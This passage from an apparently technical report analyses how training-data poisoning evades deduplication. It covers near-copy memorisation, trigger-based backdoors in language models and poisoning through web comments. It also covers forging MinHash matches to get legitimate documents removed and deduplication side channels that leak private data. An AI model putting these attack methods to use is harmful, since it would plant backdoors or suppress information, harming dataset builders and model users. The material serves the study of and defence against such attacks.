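Substring removal usually needs a shared run of at least 50 tokens. An attacker can get below that on average with four evenly spaced replacements, but needs eight if the positions are random. Even spacing therefore lets the attacker keep more of the memorisation.

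The experiment provides little evidence about MinHash, which compares whole documents, because the passages were inside long books. By the earlier estimate, an attacker would have to change about 7% of the words for 250 standalone copies to get past FineWeb's MinHash setting. The row for eight replacements is closest to that rate, and there the model still detected the passages nearly as well as it did after ten exact copies.

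### Expressing near-copies as exact copies

An AUC shows that near-copies help, but not how many exact copies would have the same effect. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye introduced a measure for this in *The mosaic memory of large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) and applied it to four other models (GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B). They again hid passages in books and trained the models further on those books. They also repeated the training with one exact copy of each passage, then two, and so on, to find how many gave the same AUC as a set of near-copies.

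In one run, a model memorised as much from an original and nine near-copies, each with 10 tokens replaced, as it would have from 6.36 exact copies. The original counts as one of those, so each near-copy had about 0.60 of the effect of an exact copy (5.36/9). The table shows averages over five runs for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Tokens replaced, of 100 | Value of each near-copy (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
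| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

The paper's headline figure, that a near-copy can count for as much as 0.8 of an exact copy, is about right for a passage with 5% of its tokens replaced. With 10% replaced, the figure ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 across the four models. Imperial College London's news release about the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), gives 60–80% for 10% modification, which fits the paper's results when other kinds of edit are included.

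Interpolating between these values suggests that a near-copy with 7% of its tokens replaced has roughly 0.73 times the effect of an exact copy. If that rate held for 250 copies, the original and 249 altered versions would have about the same effect as 180 exact copies, so the attacker would lose about a quarter of the effect by rewording. If the attacker had published 250 exact copies instead, MinHash deduplication across the whole dataset would have left only one, removing nearly all of the effect.

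Inserting words reduces memorisation even less. When Shilov and colleagues split each passage into blocks of 20 tokens and put one random token between blocks, each altered copy still counted for 0.83 of an exact copy. The longest unchanged run was 20 tokens, well below the usual minimum for substring removal. With ten random tokens between blocks, the value was 0.70. Changing the order of the text reduced memorisation more. Reversing the relative order of just 10% of token pairs lowered the value to about 0.53.

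These tests measure whether a model's predictions reveal that it has seen a passage, but an attacker may need the model to output the passage. To test this, the researchers gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared their continuations with the true text using BLEU, which measures overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 1. For a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, the average score was 0.31 after ten exact copies, 0.17 when the near-copies had 10 tokens replaced and 0.06 after a single copy. Near-copies make reproduction more likely, but it remains rare. Even after ten exact copies, the model completed only 5 of the 100 passages perfectly.

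The value of a near-copy stayed similar when the researchers changed the learning rate or the method of detecting memorisation. It was also similar for GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and slightly higher for one with 125 million. However, all the models were small and had finished their main training before they saw the passages, and the books contained only about 9 million tokens. The experiments don't show how much a model would retain from 250 copies scattered among trillions of tokens. The estimate of 180 therefore applies to the relative value of near-copies, and the absolute effect could be much smaller.

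### Rewriting the whole text

Shilov and colleagues also tested full paraphrases, written by three language models.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Average four-token runs shared with the original | Value of each paraphrase (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording had more effect. Even the best ones had less effect than copies with 15% of their tokens replaced by random ones. Those replacements often made the text meaningless, but the copies still counted for 0.43. The researchers conclude that this kind of memorisation depends mainly on shared wording and less on shared meaning.

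The paper's 2024 version emphasized meaning more, because plausible replacement words gave a higher AUC than random ones. The 2026 results also show this advantage. With 10 tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.65 for plausible words and 0.54 for random words. But replacing five more tokens, all with plausible words, lowered the AUC by slightly more than that difference.

An attacker who wants a model to remember exact wording is therefore better off making a few well-placed substitutions than paraphrasing. Paraphrasing may work much better for planting a fact. The paraphrase experiment measured only whether the model recognised the original passage, and a model can retain a claim without remembering the sentence that stated it. Cui and colleagues' models learned about Heritage Pie from documents that had almost no phrases in common. More capable models may also depend less on exact wording and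 more on meaning, as Kazdan and colleagues' work on translations suggests.

### Near-copies in ordinary training data

Ordinary datasets contain many large groups of near-copies that have survived deduplication, so a builder can't identify an attack just by finding such a group.

Shilov and colleagues (2024) sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that occur between 32 and about 1,000 times in a version of The Pile without its copyrighted parts. Almost 30% of them had at least one near-copy that differed in no more than four tokens, and for 10% the near-copies outnumbered the exact copies. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only sequences that were themselves repeated. Carlini and colleagues also used repeated passages from The Pile, so some of the memorisation they attributed to exact copies may have come from near-copies.

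The 2026 paper examined SlimPajama, whose builders had already cut 49.6% of the original data by removing near-duplicate documents. More than 700,000 passages of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times each. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the dataset for near-copies and scaled up the counts. On average, each passage had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from harmless templates, such as software licences and Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ in little more than the name and a few details.

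Substring removal with a 50-token minimum would have left about 2,500 near-copies of each passage within 20 edits, and about 6,000 within 30. The researchers trained GPT-Neo on some of the real near-copies and found values close to those for artificial ones. A near-copy with up to 10 edits counted as 0.71 of an exact copy, and one with 41 to 50 edits counted as 0.32.

Passages with 1,000 exact copies are not typical of the dataset, so these averages cannot be applied to all of it. The averages do show that an attack would be hard to spot by counting near-copies, because a group of 250 similar passages would be small next to the groups that licences and templates form. Shilov and colleagues note that someone could use varied copies to make a model memorise biased opinions or misinformation.

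### Poisoned documents that share only a trigger

Some attacks need no near-copies. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

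Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The ordinary text and the gibberish differed from document to document. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

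Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data and did not test deduplication. Deduplication would probably have removed very few of them, because any two documents share almost no shingles and the trigger is far too short for substring removal. A quality filter would be a more promising defence, because at least half of each document is random tokens.

The researchers' other pretraining backdoor used more natural text. They inserted a three-word trigger into ordinary English documents and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation, to teach the model to switch languages after the trigger. They added these documents to the training data for Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training from a version saved halfway through its original training. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had seen. These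 documents have little in common with each other and contain no gibberish for a filter to detect.

Deduplication helps more when the attacker needs many copies of one text, such as a false news story. If the same threshold applied, a builder would only have to remove enough copies to bring the number below it. Under FineWeb's setting, 20 changes in each 504-word copy would leave somewhat more than 60 of 250 copies, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments. With 35 changes, at least 238 would remain, and the attacker could easily publish a few more to replace those removed. This comparison is rough because the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 and may differ for another behaviour or for documents that resemble each other.

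### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker first has to get the 250 documents into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments posted on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages already in Common Crawl and replaced the comments with their own. The poisoned comments were short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words in total. The researchers then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, the dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models.

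They multiplied three probabilities:

1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. Of the comments placed on such pages, 71.9% were still there after text extraction.
3. Of the pages whose comments got that far, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

An attempt on a randomly chosen page therefore has a 0.13% chance of putting a comment into the training set. The poison accounted for little of the loss in the last step, since even pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time.

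The researchers also added a document-level deduplication step, which did not affect survival. This fits the earlier estimate for passages hidden inside otherwise different pages, since a 37-word comment is too small a part of a page for MinHash to match two pages that share it. Substring removal could do better, but a comment of this length is only about 50 tokens, right at the usual minimum, and Olmo 3's version would miss it because its minimum is 500 bytes. An attacker could therefore post the same comment everywhere without rewording it.

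Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. That range includes pages that don't accept comments, which an attacker could skip. On pages that accept comments, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough. The real number would be higher, because moderators and spam filters would remove some comments and Common Crawl would not visit every page.

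It is also unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents from the backdoor experiments. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of a comment.

### Text generated anew for every crawler

Some website owners are already trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the tools they use. One is Poison Fountain, a service that produces text and code containing deliberate errors. Website owners can configure their servers to pass requests from AI crawlers to it. Others are crawler traps such as Nepenthes, which lead a crawler through an endless series of linked pages of generated text.

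Poison Fountain generates new text for each request. Of the 2,000 responses the researchers requested, 98.0% were unique. They then searched Common Crawl's monthly snapshots from January to June 2026 for pages these tools had produced.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's self-built trap | 179 | 55 |

Exact deduplication would remove none of the 14 Poison Fountain documents and only 16 of the Nepenthes captures, but more than two thirds of the captures from the self-built trap. An attacker can therefore evade exact matching with almost no effort by generating fresh text, although MinHash can still match distinct documents if they are similar enough.

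Other filters offered uneven protection. Poison Fountain's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a code-preparation pipeline, 93.6% of the time, nearly as often as unfiltered code from GitHub (95.0%). Only 16.4% of the output from crawler traps passed text filters, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%. One Nepenthes page captured in early 2025 had already reached FineWeb.

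Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so their study shows that such text can reach a training set but not that it changes a model. There is reason to doubt that Poison Fountain changes models at its present scale. The researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand and found errors in 68.0%, but the errors varied widely and included invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic. The documents in the backdoor experiments all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. The result for 250 such documents therefore gives no reason to expect an effect from fourteen documents with unrelated errors.

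### Effects after further training

After pretraining, developers train models further to act as assistants and refuse harmful requests. A poisoned document's effect must survive this training to change the models people use.

Graf and colleagues tested comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each pair of brands, they mixed 40 short texts into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows averages over three pairs of brands, before and after instruction tuning (training on example conversations).

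| Model size | Poison, share of tokens | Preference before tuning | Preference after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | none | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| 65 million | 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion | none | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest amount of poison shifted the larger model by 11 percentage points before tuning, but by only two or three points afterward. With 20 test sentences per pair of brands, a difference that small is weak evidence of a lasting effect. A version of the poison without question-and-answer labels, which would be harder to filter out, had no measurable effect on the larger model after tuning.

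Even at 0.001%, the smallest amount tested, the larger model's training data contained about 520,000 tokens of poison, or roughly 10,000 comments. With only 40 different texts, each must have appeared about 260 times. The experiment therefore supports the idea that identical comments can change a model if they escape document-level deduplication, but an attacker would have to get thousands of them into the data.

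Souly and colleagues also found that later training weakened their backdoors. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the language-switching trigger's success rate. In Pythia, fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers reduced it to almost zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%.

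Those examples trained the models to do the opposite of the planted behaviour. A builder who does not know about a backdoor might not include anything that counteracts it so directly. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who planted backdoors during fine-tuning and found that they were more likely to survive safety training in larger models.

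## Estimating what it takes to get a legitimate text removed

To get a legitimate text removed, an attacker needs to write a page that deduplication wrongly flags as a copy of it. If a pipeline treats two documents as duplicates whenever they match in a single band, an attacker who knows its hash functions can write such a page with nearly all of the text different from the original.

We calculated the estimates that have no named source from the MinHash formula and published settings. They give the chance of a match, but whether the target is then removed also depends on the retention rule.

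### Matching a text in one band

The earlier example sentence, "The city closed the bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks", shows why one band is easy to match. Under hash function 2, its smallest value was 12 and came from "closed the bridge". Under hash function 3, it was 15 and came from "after engineers found". If these two functions form a band, the sentence's other seven shingles have no effect on that band. A sentence about something else can contain both phrases:

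- The museum closed the bridge exhibit after engineers found mice.

This sentence has six other three-word shingles. It matches the original in that band if none of them has a value below 12 under hash function 2 or below 15 under hash function 3.

The same reasoning applies to a whole page. Suppose the target has n shingles and each band holds r values. The attacker's page contains the r shingles that supply the target's values in one band, plus m shingles that are not in the target.

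1. Under one hash function, the two pages agree if the smallest value among all n + m shingles belongs to one of the target's shingles.
2. Every shingle is equally likely to have the smallest value, so this happens with probability n/(n + m).
3. All r values in the band agree with probability (n/(n + m))^r.

FineWeb uses bands of eight values. If the target has 500 shingles and the attacker's page shares 8 of them and has 500 others, the chance of a match is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. The pages have 1,000 different shingles between them, so their similarity is only 0.8%. Two pages that were this similar by chance would match under FineWeb's setting with a probability of about 2 × 10^-16.

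The attacker can improve the odds by writing a shorter page. The attacker can also write most of the page first, check which of the 14 bands it could still match, and then add the eight phrases for one of them. The table shows the average chance that a first draft works against a 500-shingle target.

| Other shingles on the page | True similarity | Match in one band chosen in advance | Match in the best of 14 bands |
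|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% | 23% | 97.5% |
| 250 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 43% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 0.39% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.015% | 0.2% |

The last column is slightly too high, because adding a phrase creates new shingles where it joins the surrounding text. A five-word phrase in the middle of a page creates up to eight new shingles, so eight phrases account for about 64 of the other shingles. A page with only 100 other shingles would have about 112 words, 40 of them copied from the target. It might read strangely enough to fail a quality filter. On a page with 500 other shingles, the copied phrases make up about 8% of the text.

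Long documents are easier targets because the chance of a match depends on the ratio of n to m. When the target is longer, an attacker can write a longer page without lowering that chance. A page with 500 other shingles matches a 3,000-shingle report in a chosen band 29% of the time. Evasion is harder for longer documents because they need more changes.

The attacker also has to predict what text the pipeline will extract from the target page, but small mistakes matter little. If the extracted text contained 20 shingles the attacker had not expected, for example from a caption, all eight values would stay the same about 73% of the time.

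The attacker must know the hash functions to work out which phrases to copy, but many builders use functions that anyone can reproduce. For example, NVIDIA documents a default seed of 42 for the MinHash step in its NeMo Curator software, though a builder can choose a secret seed.

*Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* describes an attack that forges matches for SimHash, a hash related to MinHash. Google has used SimHash to find near-duplicate web pages and later proposed it for grouping people with similar browsing histories. SimHash gives each item in a set a random list of numbers, adds up the lists, and records only whether each total is positive or negative. The attack searched for a selection from 32 websites that produced a chosen hash. It succeeded 95% of the time for 10-bit hashes, in about two seconds, but only 11% of the time for 25-bit hashes. Each SimHash bit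 depends on every item in the set, so a change that corrects one bit can make others wrong. A MinHash value depends on a single shingle, so it is easier to control.

### Which pipelines accept a single band

Like FineWeb, the pipelines in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* and *LSHBloom* (2024) count two documents as duplicates if they agree in any band. *LSHBloom* presents a method for deduplicating very large collections with less memory.

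*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a way of combining multilingual datasets, uses the same bands as FineWeb, but only to find candidate duplicates. It then compares their whole signatures and requires an estimated similarity above 0.8. A page that matches only in one forged band agrees on 8 of 112 values, or 7%, so this pipeline would not treat it as a duplicate.

The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* sometimes skips its full edit-distance test for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, so the test does not always protect them. Forging a match is also easiest when the document is very long.

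### Using more values per band

A builder can make forgery harder by putting more values in each band. With 20 values per band and 500 other shingles, the chance of matching a chosen band falls to (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

However, genuine near-duplicates must also agree on every value in at least one band to be caught. Suppose FineWeb divided its 112 values into 7 bands of 16 instead of 14 bands of 8. The chance of forging a chosen band would fall from 1 in 256 to 1 in 65,536, but the pipeline would catch only 18% of pairs that are 80% similar, compared with 92% now. To catch the rest, the builder would have to add bands, which would take more computing and give the attacker more bands to choose from.

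The next table compares published settings for a 500-shingle target and a page with 500 other shingles. It includes the 20 bands of 13 in *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), a report on a language model for the energy sector. The figures cover only the bands, not later steps such as the EnergyGPT pipeline's removal of false positives.

| Setting | Hash values per document | Match in one chosen band | Match in the best band | Pairs caught at similarity 0.80 |
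|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | 112 | 1 in 256 | 5.3% | 92% |
| Olmo 3 (26 bands of 11) | 286 | 1 in 2,048 | 1.3% | 90% |
| EnergyGPT (20 bands of 13) | 260 | 1 in 8,192 | 0.24% | 68% |
| Japanese web corpus (40 bands of 20) | 800 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.004% | 37% |
| RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) | 9,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.04% | 99.5% |

RefinedWeb combines a high detection rate with a low chance of forgery, but only by computing far more hash values. Deduplication of the Japanese corpus may catch even fewer near-duplicates than the table shows. Its paper lists 40 bands, which would catch 99.4% of pairs that are 90% similar, but gives a match rate of 92.5% for those pairs, which fits 20 bands.

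The table overstates the protection from long bands because its figures are for an attacker who discards each failed draft and starts again. An attacker who has the hash functions can identify the shingles that prevent a match and reword only those. With 500 other shingles, there is on average one such shingle per hash function, so about 8 in a band of 8 and 20 in a band of 20. The band with the fewest typically has about two under FineWeb's setting and about five under RefinedWeb's. Occasionally an edit introduces another such shingle, but most edits succeed. This attacker would therefore need only a few more edits under RefinedWeb's setting than under FineWeb's, not thousands of times more work.

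### Linking unrelated documents

A crafted page can get a document removed even if the retention rule discards the crafted page. If it contains the right phrases from two unrelated documents, A and B, it can match A in one band and B in another. A pipeline that clusters all linked documents then puts A and B in the same cluster and drops at least one of them.

If the page has 250 other shingles, a first draft would match each 500-shingle document about 43% of the time under FineWeb's setting, and both about 18% of the time. A page can match at most one unrelated document per band in this way, so with 14 bands it can match up to 14 documents. A rule that favours trusted sources would not necessarily help, because the attacker could link the target to a page from a source that the rule ranks higher, and the program would keep that page instead of the target.

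The attacker could also link the target to an existing cluster, which may be very large. LLM360, the project behind K2-V2, gives an example in its blog post *why legacy bucket unionization breaks lsh minhash dedup*. Linking all documents that shared a bucket in a collection of 1.62 billion web documents from ClueWeb22 produced one cluster of 28.8 million. If a pipeline keeps one random document per cluster, it will almost certainly remove any given document linked to that one.

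Joining a large cluster may be easy. *K2-V2* reports that clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contain templated text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. An attacker can copy such text onto a page without knowing the hash functions, and would then need to forge only the match with the target. But the page would have to be mostly template, leaving little room for other text.

LLM360 instead proposes keeping as many documents as possible, with at most one from each bucket. If A and B each share a bucket with the crafted page but not with each other, the program can keep both and drop the crafted page. Finding the largest possible set is too slow for billions of documents, so LLM360 approximates it.

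| Collection | Documents kept, old method | Documents kept, new method | Largest cluster, old method | Largest cluster, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb22 (1.62 billion) | 1,255 million | 1,319 million | 28.8 million | 1.9 million |
| HPLT v2 (3.98 billion) | 2,574 million | 2,639 million | 574,714 | 3,783 |

The new method also ran deduplication with several independent sets of hash functions, so the clustering rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary linking discards tens of millions of documents that a less sweeping rule would keep, even without an attacker.

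This rule prevents one kind of removal but makes another easier. The rule's approximate method first keeps documents that appear in only one bucket. Suppose an attacker publishes two pages that are crafted to match the target in different bands but don't match each other. Because the target would then be in two buckets and each page in only one, the program would keep both pages and drop the target, unless it also ranked documents by source. Yang and colleagues' PUFFER avoids chains because it forms no clusters, but a direct match can still remove the target.

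### False matches without an attacker

Unrelated documents also end up in the same cluster by accident. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) reports a check of about 10,000 duplicate pairs from ROMIP, a test collection of web pages. The check found that linking had created four large false clusters of 50 to 60 documents each. Many individual pairs were also false matches between pages with similar standard text around the main content.

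Images can form the same kind of chain. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) shows a picture of a cat changing into a picture of a dog through small steps, each within the near-duplicate threshold. No division of such a sequence is obviously correct. The paper's system first links everything, then splits the clusters where the links look wrong.

Shared templates are the most common cause of false matches. If two pages share 300 template shingles and each has 50 of its own, their similarity is 300/400, or 0.75, and FineWeb's setting matches them 77% of the time. Deduplication could therefore remove a company's short product recall notice because an unrelated notice uses the same template.

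An attacker could cause this deliberately by copying the template and writing a different notice. The attacker wouldn't need to know the hash functions, and computing the exact similarity might not expose the attack. If each page had only 30 shingles of its own, the pair's similarity would be 0.83, above the usual threshold of 0.8.

Some builders remove templated pages on purpose. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026), which describes how South Slavic Wikipedia text was prepared, uses MinHash to find and remove articles that follow a template. Builders who want to keep the unique part of a page can strip the template before computing shingles. Penedo and colleagues extracted FineWeb's text from the original web pages because Common Crawl's ready-made text files contained too much boilerplate and menu text. They did this to improve the models, but the change also leaves less shared text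 to cause false matches.

### Using deduplication to reveal private data

The closest published demonstration comes from privacy research. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) uses deduplication to find out whether a chosen image was in a model's training data. The attacker adds near-copies of the image to the data before deduplication, then queries the trained model to see whether it learned them. If it did not, deduplication probably removed them because the chosen image was present.

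The researchers gave the near-copies a wrong label, so that a model would output that label only if it had trained on them. They also added a small checkerboard pattern to make the images easier to memorise.

A single copy is not enough when the program keeps one item from each group, because it might keep the attacker's copy. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore made several copies, each similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate but not similar enough to count as a duplicate of any other copy. The program keeps all the copies if the target is absent, but if the target is present, it puts them all in one group and keeps at most one copy.

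The pipeline they attacked compared images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, with a threshold of 0.9. They chose a position for each copy's embedding that had a similarity of 0.9 to the target and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the other copies' positions. They then adjusted each image's pixels until its embedding was close to the chosen position.

They tested the attack on 250 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, using the default settings of a popular open-source tool. The table shows how many of the training images the attack identified at two false-alarm rates. The first row gives the result of the best earlier attack, on data that had not been deduplicated.

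| Deduplication | Copies added per target | Identified, 0.1% false alarms | Identified, 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 30.5% | 6.3% |
| Exact, keep one | 1 | 45.6% | 40.9% |
| Near-duplicate, keep one | 8 | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Exact or near-duplicate, delete all | 1 | 99.6% | 98.0% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact threshold. When the attacker's guess was off by up to 2%, an average of about six copies still survived if the target was absent, and only one if it was present. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that choosing the threshold at random would not stop the attack.

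These experiments also removed legitimate images, though this was not their purpose. If the program keeps one of nine linked images at random, the target survives only one time in nine. If it deletes every image that has a duplicate, adding a single copy of the target always gets the target removed. The researchers measured what the attacker could learn but did not measure the loss to the model.

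The delete-all result matters for text because RefinedWeb's substring removal cuts every occurrence of a repeated passage. An attacker could quote 50 tokens of an article on an otherwise different page, and the program would cut the passage from both. The attacker would not need to forge a match or know the hash functions. But RefinedWeb processed its data in 100 separate parts, and a quotation works only if it falls into the same part as the article. The attacker would need to put the passage on about 230 different pages to have a 90% chance of removing it from the article.

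Debenedetti and colleagues also describe how substring removal could reveal a missing word. Suppose an attacker knows the text of someone's medical form except for the diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker publishes a set of short texts. Each contains a different 50-token stretch of the form, with that diagnosis filled in, between two unusual phrases. Deduplication cuts out the stretches only if the diagnosis is correct, leaving the two phrases side by side. The trained model would then give that pair a higher probability than the pairs for other diagnoses.

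### Why differential privacy does not prevent the leak

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the result. Changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^epsilon, apart from a small allowance for failure, where epsilon is a number that sets the strength of the limit (an epsilon of 1 gives a factor of about 2.7). DP-SGD, a common training method, achieves this by limiting each example's influence and adding random noise.

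The calculation covers the data that reach training, but deduplication happens earlier. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-copies of one image to the CIFAR-10 training data. Adding or removing that image then changed 256 examples in the deduplicated data, but the noise was only large enough to hide a change in one.

They trained 128 models with DP-SGD and used the attack to estimate how much information leaked.

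| Epsilon promised by the training method | Epsilon of the whole system, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

An epsilon of 7.5 allows a factor of about 1,800, compared with 2.7 for an epsilon of 1. The mathematics of DP-SGD was correct, but the guarantee did not apply to the data as the builder had collected them. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because leaving duplicates in is a greater privacy risk.

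Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, worked out privacy guarantees that cover both steps. They found that deduplication weakens privacy only moderately if no group of near-duplicates is large. In the worst case, the items in a dataset are all far from each other but close to one missing item. Adding that item causes deduplication to remove all the others, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

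Hu and colleagues consider such datasets of little practical interest, but note that Debenedetti and colleagues' attack used a similar arrangement. An attacker can create such a dataset on purpose. Hu and colleagues suggest that a system could test for dangerous datasets and refuse to produce a result, provided the refusal reveals nothing private. They work this out in detail for a different processing step and say the same approach would work for others.

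Other ways of selecting data have the same weakness. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use a private dataset to choose public training examples. They added a few examples to the public data, each designed so that it was likely to be selected only if a certain private item was present. Models trained only on the selected public data still revealed information about the private items.

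### The missing demonstration

No published experiment appears to have used deduplication to remove a chosen document from a pretraining corpus and then shown that a model lacked the information. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer described the idea for images in 2020, as a "poisoning attack via collision" that could make a duplicate-detection system behave in harmful ways. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the removal of training data, but usually by an insider, such as a participant in a legal AI project who withholds every document about a particular law. An outsider could gain some of the same power by forging duplicates.

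Such an attack on a web-scale dataset would face several practical obstacles:

- The crawler must collect the crafted page, and any filters that run before deduplication must accept it.
- The crafted page and the target must be in the same snapshot and the same part of the corpus. In FineWeb, the attacker would have to succeed separately in every snapshot that contains the target.
- Mirror copies of the target would usually join its cluster, and the program might keep one of those.
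- Other pages may report the same facts in different words. They would not match the crafted page, so the attacker would have to target each of them separately.

The attack is therefore most plausible against information that appears on only one or two pages, because a widely reported fact would probably remain in the training data after any single document was removed.

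## Choosing which copy of a document to keep

An altered copy of an article can replace the original without a forged match if the retention rule favours the copy. Suppose someone republishes a 504-word article with one figure in the middle changed. The two versions share 495 of 505 distinct five-word shingles, a similarity of 0.98, so most near-duplicate detectors would match them. The retention rule then determines which figure stays in the training data.

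Dataset builders have documented all the rules below. The attacks are inferences from how the rules work, and there appear to be no published tests of them.

### First seen

The simplest rule keeps whichever copy the program reaches first. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* describes a pipeline that works this way so that repeated runs give the same result. *SEDD* (2025), which presents a deduplication system for graphics processors, gives the similar example of keeping the document with the lowest index.

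"First" refers to the order in which the program reads its files, which may be unrelated to publication dates. If the builder reads web snapshots from oldest to newest, the program keeps the earliest captured version and drops an altered copy that appears a year later, however many more of them are published. But the earliest captured version can itself be a copy. If a site republishes a news article within the hour and the crawler visits that site first, the program keeps the republished version and drops the original.

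A rule that keeps the earliest copy also blocks honest corrections. When a publisher fixes a wrong figure on its own page, the rule removes the corrected page as a later near-duplicate and leaves the error in the training set.

### Newest first

A builder can reverse this by reading the snapshots from newest to oldest. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did so in *WanJuan-CC* for a dataset built from about 68 billion English documents in Common Crawl, so their program kept the most recent copy. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* also keeps the version with the latest crawl date, after checking the documents' Jaccard similarity. That check doesn't stop an altered copy from replacing the original, because the two really are similar.

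Keeping the most recently crawled copy lets publishers' corrections through, but it also lets through an attacker's version if that was crawled last. An attacker can't be sure of displacing a page that the crawler visits often, because each capture gives the page a new date, even if its content is old. If both versions are in the newest snapshot, the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties or which page the crawler visited later. Pages that have gone offline are much easier targets because the crawler can't capture them again.

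An attacker may not need to change an article's text to get it removed from WanJuan-CC. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates before they applied their safety filters, which include a list of about 13 million blocked domains. If someone posted an exact copy of an article on a blocked domain and the crawler captured it last, deduplication would keep the copy instead of the original, and the safety filter would then delete the copy. A builder can prevent this by applying the blocklist before deduplication, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb2.

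### A random member

According to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a report on a collection of European Portuguese web text, FineWeb keeps a random member of each cluster, which is also the default in Datatrove, the software FineWeb's developers used. The original therefore has an even chance of being kept if the cluster contains one altered copy, and a one-in-ten chance if it contains nine.

FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, so it chooses which copy to keep in each one. Suppose the original and one altered copy both appear in ten snapshots. On average, the dataset keeps five captures of each, and the chance that it omits the original is 1 in 1,024. With nine altered copies in every snapshot, that chance rises to 35%. The dataset usually contains both true and false versions, which may still be enough for an attacker who wants to lower a model's confidence in a fact.

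If a pipeline deduplicates all snapshots together and keeps one capture at random from each cluster, every capture of a page counts as a member. If the crawler has captured the original 40 times and an altered copy twice, the pipeline would keep the altered copy only about 5% of the time. Long-lived pages are therefore harder to replace than a page published last month.

### Curated sources first

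The pipeline in *K2-V2* keeps curated documents over documents from Common Crawl, and recent documents over older ones. It should therefore remove an altered copy of a Wikipedia article on an ordinary website, whatever the copy's date. But most web pages have no counterpart in a curated source, so the pipeline keeps an altered copy of such a page if the copy has the later date.

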